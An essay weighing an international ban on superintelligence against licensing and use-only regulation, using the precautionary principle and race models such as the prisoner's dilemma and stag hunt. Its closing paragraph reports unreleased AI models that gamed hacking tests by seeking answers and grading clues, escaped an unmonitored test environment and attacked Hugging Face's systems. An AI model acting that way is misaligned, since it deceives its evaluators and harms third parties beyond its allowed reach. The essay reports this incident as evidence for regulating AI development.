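*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports a ban on superintelligence but concedes that "bans are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies". It makes an exception because nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence. No one can tell with any certainty from a system's weights why it made a choice or how it would behave in a new situation, so a licensing authority would have nothing reliable to check. The proposal also rejects the usual practice of adapting to a technology as problems appear, on the grounds that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against.

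The treaty would limit the lost benefits by letting people keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But it would forbid new training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, and the halt might last for decades. The treaty's proponents admit that it would give up useful AI, hurt financial markets, end America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule.

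They add that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point to the nuclear industry, where governments act on risks that are hundreds of times less likely. This is good evidence that governments should do something. But the 10% is the risk on the present course, and the choice between strict licensing and a ban depends on how much risk would remain under each. If 2% would remain under licensing and 1% under a ban, the ban would reduce the risk by one more percentage point. That may well be enough to justify a ban when the loss is extinction, but its defenders would have to show that a ban really would leave less risk than licensing, which is much harder to know.

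A ban also has to cover the technology that poses the danger. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, want a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence but oppose a domestic halt to data-centre construction. They expect that companies would respond to a halt by improving their algorithms, using existing centres or building abroad, and that the United States would lose economic and military strength while the danger remained. They would prohibit only superintelligence, and would regulate and monitor chips and current models, which have many other uses. If they are right about how companies would react, a halt to construction gives up benefits without making harm much less likely. The delay may still have some value, because improving algorithms also takes time.

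Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the basic case for restraint in a March 2026 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, and that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next systems won't destroy humanity, humanity dies. Opponents of restraint can deny that any realistic scenario looks like this, but those who admit that some do and still reject restraint are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those scenarios.

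This is persuasive against anyone who would refuse to slow down whatever the evidence, but it does not show that governments should stop now. An opponent could reply that supporters of a ban also have no plan for scenarios where only advanced AI can end an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith accepts that such scenarios trade off against each other, and mainly wants governments to gain the ability to stop, which the essay calls "building the brakes". The essay also lists ways that restraint could do net harm, above all by concentrating power over AI in one project or coalition, or by giving ground to authoritarian states. The comparison should count these harms against prohibition.

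Carlsmith also estimates how long a pause could be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. Other causes, such as nuclear war, have perhaps a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year. Waiting another year therefore makes sense if it reduces the danger from AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily manage this for some years, though maybe not for decades. In a 2026 model that the essay discusses, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only people alive today and finds that a delay of more than a few years is usually not in their interest. This holds even if the initial chance of death from superintelligence is 99%, because what matters is how quickly that chance falls. Carlsmith calls leaving out future generations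 a glaring omission, which seems right if the danger is extinction. Both approaches still count against keeping a pause in place until someone proves formally that AI is safe, however slow the research.

### Whether anyone can judge a technology in advance

These comparisons all depend on estimating what a technology will do before anyone has built it. In 2000, Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems argued in Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could lead to mass destruction by things that copy themselves, and called for giving up some kinds of research. Michael Dertouzos, who led MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, replied in *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) that nobody can make such judgements. Engineers built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and ended up helping people share information. Radar began as a military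 device and became essential to air travel. Dertouzos thought it arrogant to decide beforehand which technologies to forgo, since people can't agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society.

These examples show that forecasts of benefits are poor, and a government that prohibits a technology may never learn what it has lost. But the harms are just as hard to forecast, so we shouldn't assume they will be small. Requirements are also harder to set, because officials who can't foresee what a technology will do can't easily decide what to test for. Dertouzos's own forecast now looks wrong too, since he wrote in the column that he saw nothing on the research horizon that would lead to intelligent machines.

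The argument continued in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil also rejected Joy's proposal, partly because a ban would drive research underground. But he pointed out that people can recognise a danger without foreseeing every use of a technology. If every college biology laboratory could make a self-replicating pathogen, that would be dangerous whatever else the equipment was good for. Dertouzos accepted ethical guidelines and regulatory oversight as partial remedies, and the original column had already said people should stay "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". So the disagreement with Joy was largely about timing. Dertouzos assumed that people would notice the danger in time and still be able to stop.

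Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, gives reasons to doubt that assumption. Early on, a society can change a technology easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that change becomes harder because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and those who profit from it organise to protect it. A further problem with AI is that a developer can't recall published weights.

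Collingridge concluded that governments should prefer decisions that can be reversed if they turn out to be wrong, rather than try harder to predict. This counts against publishing the weights of a model whose dangers are unclear, and also against a permanent ban. Even a moratorium or a conditional prohibition may become hard to reverse if officials and companies come to depend on it.

### The precautionary principle

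The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the evidence is complete, and people often cite it in support of bans. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This leaves them free to choose a prohibition, a safety test or a warning label. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak version a truism, but it has some practical use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that authorities often disregarded early warnings, for example about asbestos and lung disease, because nobody had yet proved the connection.

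Strong versions of the precautionary principle go further and make those who want to introduce a technology prove that it is safe. Sunstein describes the legal scholar Richard Stewart's classification, in which the strictest version prohibits any activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". This is a conditional prohibition with a very demanding standard. Other versions require only a margin of safety or the best available technology, so someone who appeals to precaution still has to explain why it calls for a prohibition instead of one of these requirements.

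Sunstein's main criticism of the strong precautionary principle is that it also forbids the precautions it requires. If a government must regulate wherever there is a possible risk to health, however speculative, it must ban an AI system that designs medicines, because the system might design a poison. But the ban might leave patients without a cure, which is also a possible risk to health, so the principle forbids the ban too. Sunstein suggests that people overlook this because they mind losses more than they value equal gains and think of nature as benign, so a death from a new drug gets more attention than a death from an old disease.

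Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that most versions apply only to serious dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong version, as a rule about who must prove safety. These replies are fair when only one option could end in catastrophe, but they are less useful for AI, where Carlsmith and others also see a danger of permanent authoritarian rule if democracies hold back and their rivals don't.

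A more exact version uses a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken alone, the rule is too cautious, because it would require someone to choose an option that gains 6 or 7 over one that gains 5 or 15, however likely the 15 was. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the options that the rule rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. Superintelligence arguably meets the first and third. Much of the dispute is over whether the threat is realistic, and a seriously ill person may care a great deal about the cures that a ban would delay. If enforcing the ban could lead to nuclear war, it is also unclear which option has the better worst outcome.

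### When the harm is irreversible

Dertouzos's advice to wait until danger is imminent works best where people can recover from mistakes and learn from them, which would be impossible after human extinction. But irreversibility doesn't automatically favour a ban. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that any loss is irreversible in one sense, since time runs in one direction. That includes the death, during a pause, of a patient whom the technology might have saved.

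The formula is also hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 1,000,000, a prohibition needs to reduce the probability of harm by only 0.001 percentage points, and no one can estimate the effect of a law that precisely. The size of the benefit then hardly matters. The decision depends almost entirely on whether the prohibition reduces the danger or increases it by provoking a conflict or favouring reckless developers.

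Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that when regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm would be, they should buy an "option", which means giving up something now to be able to prevent the harm later. Suppose again that a technology brings a benefit of 10, with a 5% chance of a loss of 100. Going ahead is worth 10 − 5 = 5 on average, and a permanent ban is worth nothing. A three-year moratorium delays the benefit, which reduces it from 10 to 9. If researchers can find out in that time whether the technology is dangerous, the government will permit it if it is safe, which has a 95% chance, and ban it otherwise. The moratorium is then worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 on average, more than either alternative.

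If nobody learns anything during the three years, the government faces the same decision as before and has lost 1. The value of a moratorium therefore depends on what researchers can learn without building the dangerous system, and for AI this is uncertain. Carlsmith wants safety research on real AI systems to continue during any pause, which means allowing some of the work that a strict ban would stop.

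Allowing development to continue while evidence is gathered may also remove the option of prohibiting it later. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It counts systems as catastrophically dangerous if they could do catastrophic harm themselves, and it includes weaker systems that could substantially help to develop such systems or that someone could modify to do so. A government that permits the development or release of any of these may later be unable to impose the prohibition it had kept in reserve.

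## The claim that refusing to build is a dominated strategy

A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the other players do. Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to spend months on safety tests or skip them. The first number in each cell is company A's profit and the second is company B's.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A skips | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

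If B tests, A earns 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A earns 1 by skipping and nothing by testing. A earns more by skipping in both cases, so testing is a dominated strategy for A, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip the tests and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both tested.

Now suppose customers avoid a company that skips the tests when its rival runs them, so that the company that skips earns 2 instead of 5. Each company then does best to test if the other tests (3 against 2) and to skip if the other skips (1 against 0), so neither strategy is dominated. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Both companies prefer the equilibrium in which they both test, but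 each will test only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

### The race argument

Many opponents of a pause think that building advanced AI is like the first game. Whatever its rivals do, a company or state does better by building, so restraint is irrational however great the danger. (This is a claim about other players' choices. A dominated policy is one that does worse than another whatever the facts turn out to be.)

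*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects this argument and quotes two people who make it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a country that broke the agreement could gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash compares AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without firing and use to retaliate if attacked. But if the people who fear superintelligence are right, he argues, building it and "firing" it are the same act. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if a rival secretly built a superintelligence that worked. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

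Even if the argument is correct about companies, it doesn't count against a prohibition. If a government fines any company 3 for skipping the tests in the first table, a company that skips them earns 2 or −2 instead of 5 or 1. Testing is then the better choice whatever the other company does, and both end up with 3 instead of 1. A prisoner's dilemma between companies is therefore a reason to have a law. Carlsmith calls solving such coordination problems one of the basic functions of the state, which is why he is comparatively optimistic about domestic rules. The argument matters most between countries, because no government has authority over both the United States and China.

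### The case that a pause is impossible

The fullest version of the claim appears in a 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. The essay takes the danger of extinction seriously but argues that a global pause is impossible and that no rational country can choose to pause.

The author first explains how rivals normally manage to cooperate. Suppose the two companies in the first table meet every year, and each tests until the other cheats, after which both skip the tests for good. A cheat earns 5 once and 1 a year from then on, while honest companies earn 3 a year. Cheating therefore earns less on average if each year has a better than 50% chance of being followed by another. The folk theorem of game theory generalises this result: players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheats. According to the essay, the race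 to superintelligence has no such future, because whoever first reaches a certain level of capability can improve faster than everyone else until the others give up, leaving nobody to punish the winner.

This is a real difference from the Cold War, and it makes cooperation harder but not impossible. If cheating in the example won a prize of 100 and ended the game, it would pay unless the chance of another year was above 97%. The author also wrongly claims that the folk theorem requires some chance that the game never ends. With a 98% chance of another year, the game will almost certainly end someday, yet cheating still doesn't pay. The author accepts in a footnote that the theorem can accommodate random endings, but objects that here a player would end the game deliberately and profit from it. This is a better objection, but it assumes that the prize is worth having.

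In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race that ends when one country develops AGI, which could happen in any round. They find that both countries can still stick to cautious development. This is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, if caution brings large benefits in the meantime, and if the harm from a rushed AGI is large compared with the advantage of being first. In a stag hunt, cooperation doesn't depend on future rounds, because a player gains nothing by cheating a cooperative partner even once.

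The essay next argues that a developer might cross the decisive threshold unseen and secure its lead before anyone found out, whereas everyone would notice a nuclear attack within minutes. The author describes "splice programs", research programmes that look like ordinary AI development or safety work until they cross the threshold. Honest and dishonest programmes leave almost the same evidence until then, so the author thinks no monitoring could tell them apart in time. Secret nuclear programmes, by contrast, leak more and more evidence as they proceed.

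A commenter on the essay replied that inspectors could check for buildings instead. A treaty could forbid the most advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which would be painful but simple to verify. The author agreed that this is much easier to check, but pointed out that the decisive threshold is one of capability, and that a breakthrough might let someone reach it with permitted hardware. This worry is reasonable, but it means only that verification could weaken over time, which is much less than the author set out to prove. The essay's mathematics can't determine how quickly it would weaken, because that depends on chips and algorithms.

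The third argument uses minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. A player's regret is the difference between its payoff and the best it could have got in the same circumstances. The author believes that nobody can narrow down the chance that a rival is cheating, so a country must prepare for the worst case. It would lose much more by pausing when it could have won an enormous prize than by building when it should have paused, so building has the smaller worst-case regret.

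This is a different test from dominance. Suppose one option yields 5 or 10, depending on what a rival does, and another yields 6 or 0. The worst-case regret is 1 for the first and 10 for the second, so the rule selects the first. But the second isn't dominated, because it does better in one of the two cases. Even if the author's calculation were right, it wouldn't show that pausing is a dominated strategy.

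The calculation also leaves out the danger the commenter pointed out, that a superintelligence could escape control and harm its makers along with everyone else. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win −1, a catastrophe −9, and a world where nobody builds 0. The worst regret from pausing is then 2, which occurs if the rival wins safely (−1) when this country could have done so first (1). The worst regret from building is 9, which occurs if the rival would have paused and the system turns out to be uncontrollable. With the catastrophe included, the author's rule favours pausing. But the rule ignores probabilities and would favour pausing even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, so neither side should rely on it.

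The author conceded that the model treats winning as a reward and that the possibility of catastrophe would turn it into a lottery, but thinks this makes a pause harder to defend, because no country could tell whether its rival was using its computers for safety research or to get ahead. This is the verification problem again, and it doesn't fix the regret calculation.

Finally, the author argues that uncertainty, usually a reason for caution, is a reason for haste in this case. Hikers who don't know whether a slope will avalanche can sensibly wait, but a country can safely pause only if it is almost certain that its rival isn't cheating, and it can never be that certain. Each secret advance also makes the next one easier, so the chance that someone has begun to cheat keeps rising, and countries that foresee this start cheating now.

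But how certain a country has to be depends on the payoffs, and for many plausible payoffs it can have serious doubts about its rival and still do better by pausing. The commenter also thinks a pause would reduce the danger itself, as researchers learned how to control advanced AI. The author doubts that anyone would recognise this progress, because the same evidence could look like success to some people and failure to others. The author worries most that the countries that cheat would be the most reckless, so a pause might leave superintelligence to those least likely to build it safely. This is a good reason not to rely on a treaty that nobody can enforce. The author tentatively suggests that American and Chinese firms develop AI together instead, but this would require much of the trust that the essay says is unavailable.

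### When building alone stops paying

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* includes the danger from the start. Let W be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, D the value of a catastrophe (a negative number), and p the probability that the winner loses control and causes one. If neither country builds, nothing changes and both get 0. A country that builds while its rival pauses gets, on average,

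(1 − p) × W + p × D.

This is more than 0, so that building pays, only if

p < W ÷ (W + |D|),

where |D| is the size of the loss without its minus sign.

With the values used above (1 for a safe win, −1 for losing to a rival's safe AI and −9 for a catastrophe), the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The table shows one country's average payoffs below and above that threshold. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

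| Chance of catastrophe | This country | If the rival pauses | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | pauses | 0 | −1.4 |
| 5% | builds | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 20% | pauses | 0 | −2.6 |
| 20% | builds | −1 | −1.8 |

At a 5% risk, building is better whatever the rival does, so pausing is dominated. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries build and get −0.45, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if both paused. At a 20% risk, the game is a stag hunt. Building alone yields −1, so a country does better to pause if its rival pauses. If the rival builds, the country should still build, because the danger then exists anyway and it might at least win.

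Ash's figure of 50% is therefore right only if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as that, the threshold is 1%. The formula also doesn't include the value of losing to a rival. Fear of a Chinese victory can explain why the United States would build if China does, but not why it would build if China doesn't.

However, leaders may not value the outcomes this way. One reader of the essay observed that a politician or company head might see superintelligence as a personal chance to escape ageing and death. Such a leader might consider winning almost as good as a catastrophe is bad, which would bring the threshold close to 50%.

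According to the formula, if researchers used a pause to cut the risk from 20% to 5%, they would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to cheat would return, although cheating would be less dangerous by then. The commenter on the LessWrong essay also expected coordination to become difficult again towards the end of a pause.

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar threshold for a milder choice, between developing AGI quickly and developing it at a normal pace. In their model a slower country still has some chance, x, of finishing first. Being first is worth A, being second is worth B, and both countries pay a cost c if either one rushes. Rushing is the dominant strategy if

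(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

If A is 10, B is 2 and the slower country has a 25% chance, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 2 and a stag hunt if it is above. So Abraham and colleagues' report doesn't show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, despite its title. Another RAND analysis, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), likewise finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

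The dilemma can also disappear when the risk is very low. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses an early model to compare developers who follow safety procedures with faster ones who ignore them. If ignoring them makes development 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, the developers' interests conflict with the common good only when an unsafe developer's chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers are careful without regulation, while below it everyone gains from speed and safety rules only cause delay. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show that a race doesn't always need to be stopped.

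### If a pause only postpones superintelligence

The formula assumes that if both countries pause, nobody ever builds superintelligence. Carlsmith considers a case where somebody eventually does. If your country rushes and builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and otherwise your country leads the new global order. If a rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10%, and otherwise the new order is somewhere between one led by your country and one led by the rival.

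If the rival rushes, your country has a strong reason to rush too, since winning would bring it both a lower risk of extinction and a global order it prefers. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Carlsmith thinks a better place in the global order could easily fail to justify that added risk, which would make the game more like a stag hunt. Holding back may even be best whatever the rival does, if a second rushed project would add enough to the danger from the first.

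Unlike in the formula, how bad a rival's victory would be matters here. Suppose extinction is worth 0, living under the rival's leadership 0.5, and leading the new order 1, and that the slow route leads to an outcome halfway between the last two, worth 0.75. Rushing alone then yields 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back yields 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. But if leaders think that living under the rival is as bad as extinction, the halfway outcome is worth only 0.5. Holding back then yields 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 from rushing, so they will rush.

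Some leaders may think this way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

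*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example with the same logic. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, they will build, because 10% is less than 20%. The purpose of an agreement with China would be to change this decision by reducing the 20%.

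Katzke and Futerman think the argument for racing itself gives countries reasons to want such an agreement. People want to race because they expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. Rivals would also have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government. Anyone who accepts the premise therefore has strong reasons to prefer that nobody builds it. Someone who rejects the premise can ignore this argument, but has less reason to race.

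Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough.

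That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the danger. In the earlier game, where a catastrophe is worth −9, pausing is better only if the probability that the rival pauses exceeds

(1 − p) × W ÷ (p × |D|).

At a 50% chance of catastrophe, this comes to 11%. At a 20% chance it is 44%, and at an 11% chance, just above the threshold, it is 90%. The LessWrong essay's demand for near-certainty is therefore justified when the danger is barely large enough to make a pause worthwhile. People who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone need only weak evidence of a rival's restraint.

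### When one country is ahead

One country may be more likely to win than the other, and superintelligence may be impossible to build. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* accounts for both possibilities. Most of the researchers behind it work at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing makes a country safer but slower. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a harm of 5 means that the catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

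For two equally capable countries, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumption | Both race if the cost is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the game is a stag hunt. Uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive because a country is less sure of winning even if it cuts corners. This contradicts the claim that uncertainty favours haste, though that claim is about uncertainty over the rival's honesty.

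A large lead creates a different problem. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low. The front-runner pauses if its rival does, however small the cost of a catastrophe. If the rival races, the front-runner still pauses if the cost is above about 1.4. The laggard joins the pause only if the cost is above 3.6, because racing is its only real chance to win. At a cost of 2, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. An American lead could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less so.

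These thresholds are low partly because, in the model, a country that pauses and later wins runs no risk of catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's example leaves a 10% chance of extinction. Pausing would be less attractive if some danger remained. The researchers also assume that both countries consider a catastrophe equally bad and choose only once.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a moratorium can serve a country's own interest. An uncontrolled superintelligence threatens its developer directly, whereas a missile mainly harms the enemy and endangers its owner through retaliation. A self-interested country may therefore want a moratorium if it considers losing control bad enough compared with the advantage of winning the race. How bad is enough depends on how far ahead or behind the country is and how uncertain the technology remains.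 The essay acknowledges that present investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain from racing. It argues that they are moving towards the point where they would want a moratorium, and cites surveys, expert statements and new government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they are weak evidence of what American and Chinese leaders would accept.

### Threats of sabotage

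Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries would keep a voluntary moratorium, because their armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They expect rivals to restrain each other by force instead. A country that saw another approach superintelligence could bribe an insider to corrupt the training run, launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

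Sabotage changes the payoffs even for a country that thinks the technology fairly safe. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, building alone was worth 0.5. Suppose there is now an 80% chance that the rival disables the project first, causing a loss of 0.2 from wasted money and damage. Building alone is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.06, so pausing is better. Rivals have reason to attack the country's data centres even if they agree that its AI is controllable, because a controlled superintelligence would let the country dominate them.

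But the attack could start a war. Katzke and Futerman count the temptation to strike first among the main dangers of a race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead and act on false fears. Rivals may also not believe a threat that could lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose precautions including data centres far from cities, clear warnings about which actions would provoke which response, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

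Hendrycks and colleagues' case for sabotage fits badly with their case against a moratorium, which they call toothless partly because nobody could verify it. A saboteur also has to find the project in time. If spies can find the data centres, inspectors with permission to enter should be able to find them too. If a country can build superintelligence in secret, neither sabotage nor a treaty will stop it. The two approaches could also reinforce each other, since the threat of attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, would give countries a reason to accept inspections.

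### Doubters and the need for assurance

All these games depend on what the players believe. A leader who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good values building alone at 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.9. That leader will race even if the true risk is 50%. Carlsmith points out that a player who sees no danger may not even want an agreement, so the game is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. One such player is enough to start a race, because a rival who puts the risk at 20% but expects that player to build would get −1.8 by building and −2.6 by pausing, and so builds too.

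The public evidence about leaders' beliefs is mixed. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control. Amodei's and Musk's estimates would be enough for a stag hunt if both men also considered a catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American rush could provoke it to start.

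Even two countries that agree about the danger can end up racing if each expects the other to. Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, so treating a rival's defection as certain may help to cause it. Countries need some way to reassure each other, such as inspections. However, Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because such a project would need enormous data centres that are separate from ordinary AI services and that satellites can already see. They accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

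A country that halts development alone, without any such assurance, may only let its rival win the race. It can avoid this by committing to pause on condition that the rival pauses too, as Katzke and Futerman suggest. If both believe the risk is 20%, the rival then chooses between a joint pause, worth 0, and a joint race, worth −1.8. It should choose the pause, provided it believes the commitment and each country can tell whether the other has stopped.

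## The claim that requirements are better whatever the facts

A legislator choosing between a prohibition and a requirement has to guess whether any safeguard works and whether a ban would stop people from building the technology. These are guesses about facts, unlike those of a country deciding whether to join a race, which has to guess what its rival will do. The claim that requirements are better whatever the facts means that prohibition is a dominated policy. The claim is false if requirements fail to be better in even one possible case.

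Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 and, without safeguards, has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 100. If the government only sets requirements, people get the benefit and bear whatever risk the safeguards leave. A prohibition removes the benefit, and people then bear a risk only if outsiders build the technology anyway.

| State of the world | Requirements | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards cut the risk to 1%, and a prohibition would hold | 9 | 0 |
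| No safeguard works, and a prohibition would hold | −10 | 0 |
| Safeguards work at home, but outsiders build without them | about −11 | −20 |
| No safeguard works, and outsiders build too | −26 | −20 |

Neither policy dominates the other. Anyone who says that requirements are always better has to rule out the possibility that no safeguard works. It isn't enough to point out that foreigners will build the technology anyway, because a domestic project without effective safeguards adds to the danger from the foreign one. In the last row, two independent projects together have a 36% chance of causing the loss, compared with 20% for one. (If both projects would fail only because of the same flaw, the second adds no risk, and requirements are better by 10.)

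The weaker claim that requirements are the better bet is easier to defend. Suppose a prohibition would hold, and call the chance that no safeguard works q. Requirements then score 9 × (1 − q) − 10 × q on average, which is above zero as long as q is below 47%, so a legislator can seriously doubt the safeguards and still prefer requirements. But if the possible loss is 500, requirements score 5 when safeguards work and −90 when they don't, and q must be below about 5%. A legislator therefore has to be more confident that some safeguard works when the possible catastrophe is worse.

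### Regulating only use

Some writers would put no special requirements on developers. Perault (2025) makes this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, writing for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the issue.

Perault argues that governments have long regulated how people use a technology and not how it is made. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the government punishes the attacker rather than telling manufacturers how to make hammers. American lawmakers likewise put no obligations on the protocols behind websites and email. Laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade practices already apply to people who use AI, so Perault would fund their enforcement, for instance by training prosecutors. Rules on development wouldn't help convict a fraudster, and they would favor big companies that can assign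 dozens of lawyers to compliance over startups that can't.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argues that developing a model can't be a harmful activity, because a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others and can do no harm until somebody uses it. He also argues that developers can't guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as pen makers can't. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard warns that if the law makes creators liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create such tools. John deVadoss has also argued in the magazine IEEE Spectrum for regulating the use of AI instead of models.

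Howard also fears that licensing would concentrate power. The only sure way to stop the public from misusing a model is to withhold the model itself and offer a restricted service. Only a few companies, and anyone who stole from them, would then have the full models, and the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment that attackers need, such as machines that print DNA. The worry about power is serious, but it counts more against licensing than against a prohibition that binds everyone, because under such a prohibition nobody would have the full model.

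Perault's history is selective, since governments do control how companies make aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. Unlike these, a hammer hurts few people at a time, and a person who misuses it can go to prison. Rules on use depend on deterrence, which requires that potential offenders fear punishment and that society can recover from the crime.

In the summer of 2026, AI systems caused harm before any customer had them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how OpenAI was testing unreleased models on hacking challenges. The models looked for the answers online, and for clues to how the company would grade them, instead of solving the challenges. The test environment should have kept them off the open internet, but nobody was monitoring them, and they had enough time and computing power to keep trying until they broke out. They then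 attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other companies' tests also went wrong, and the paper cites a report that developers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

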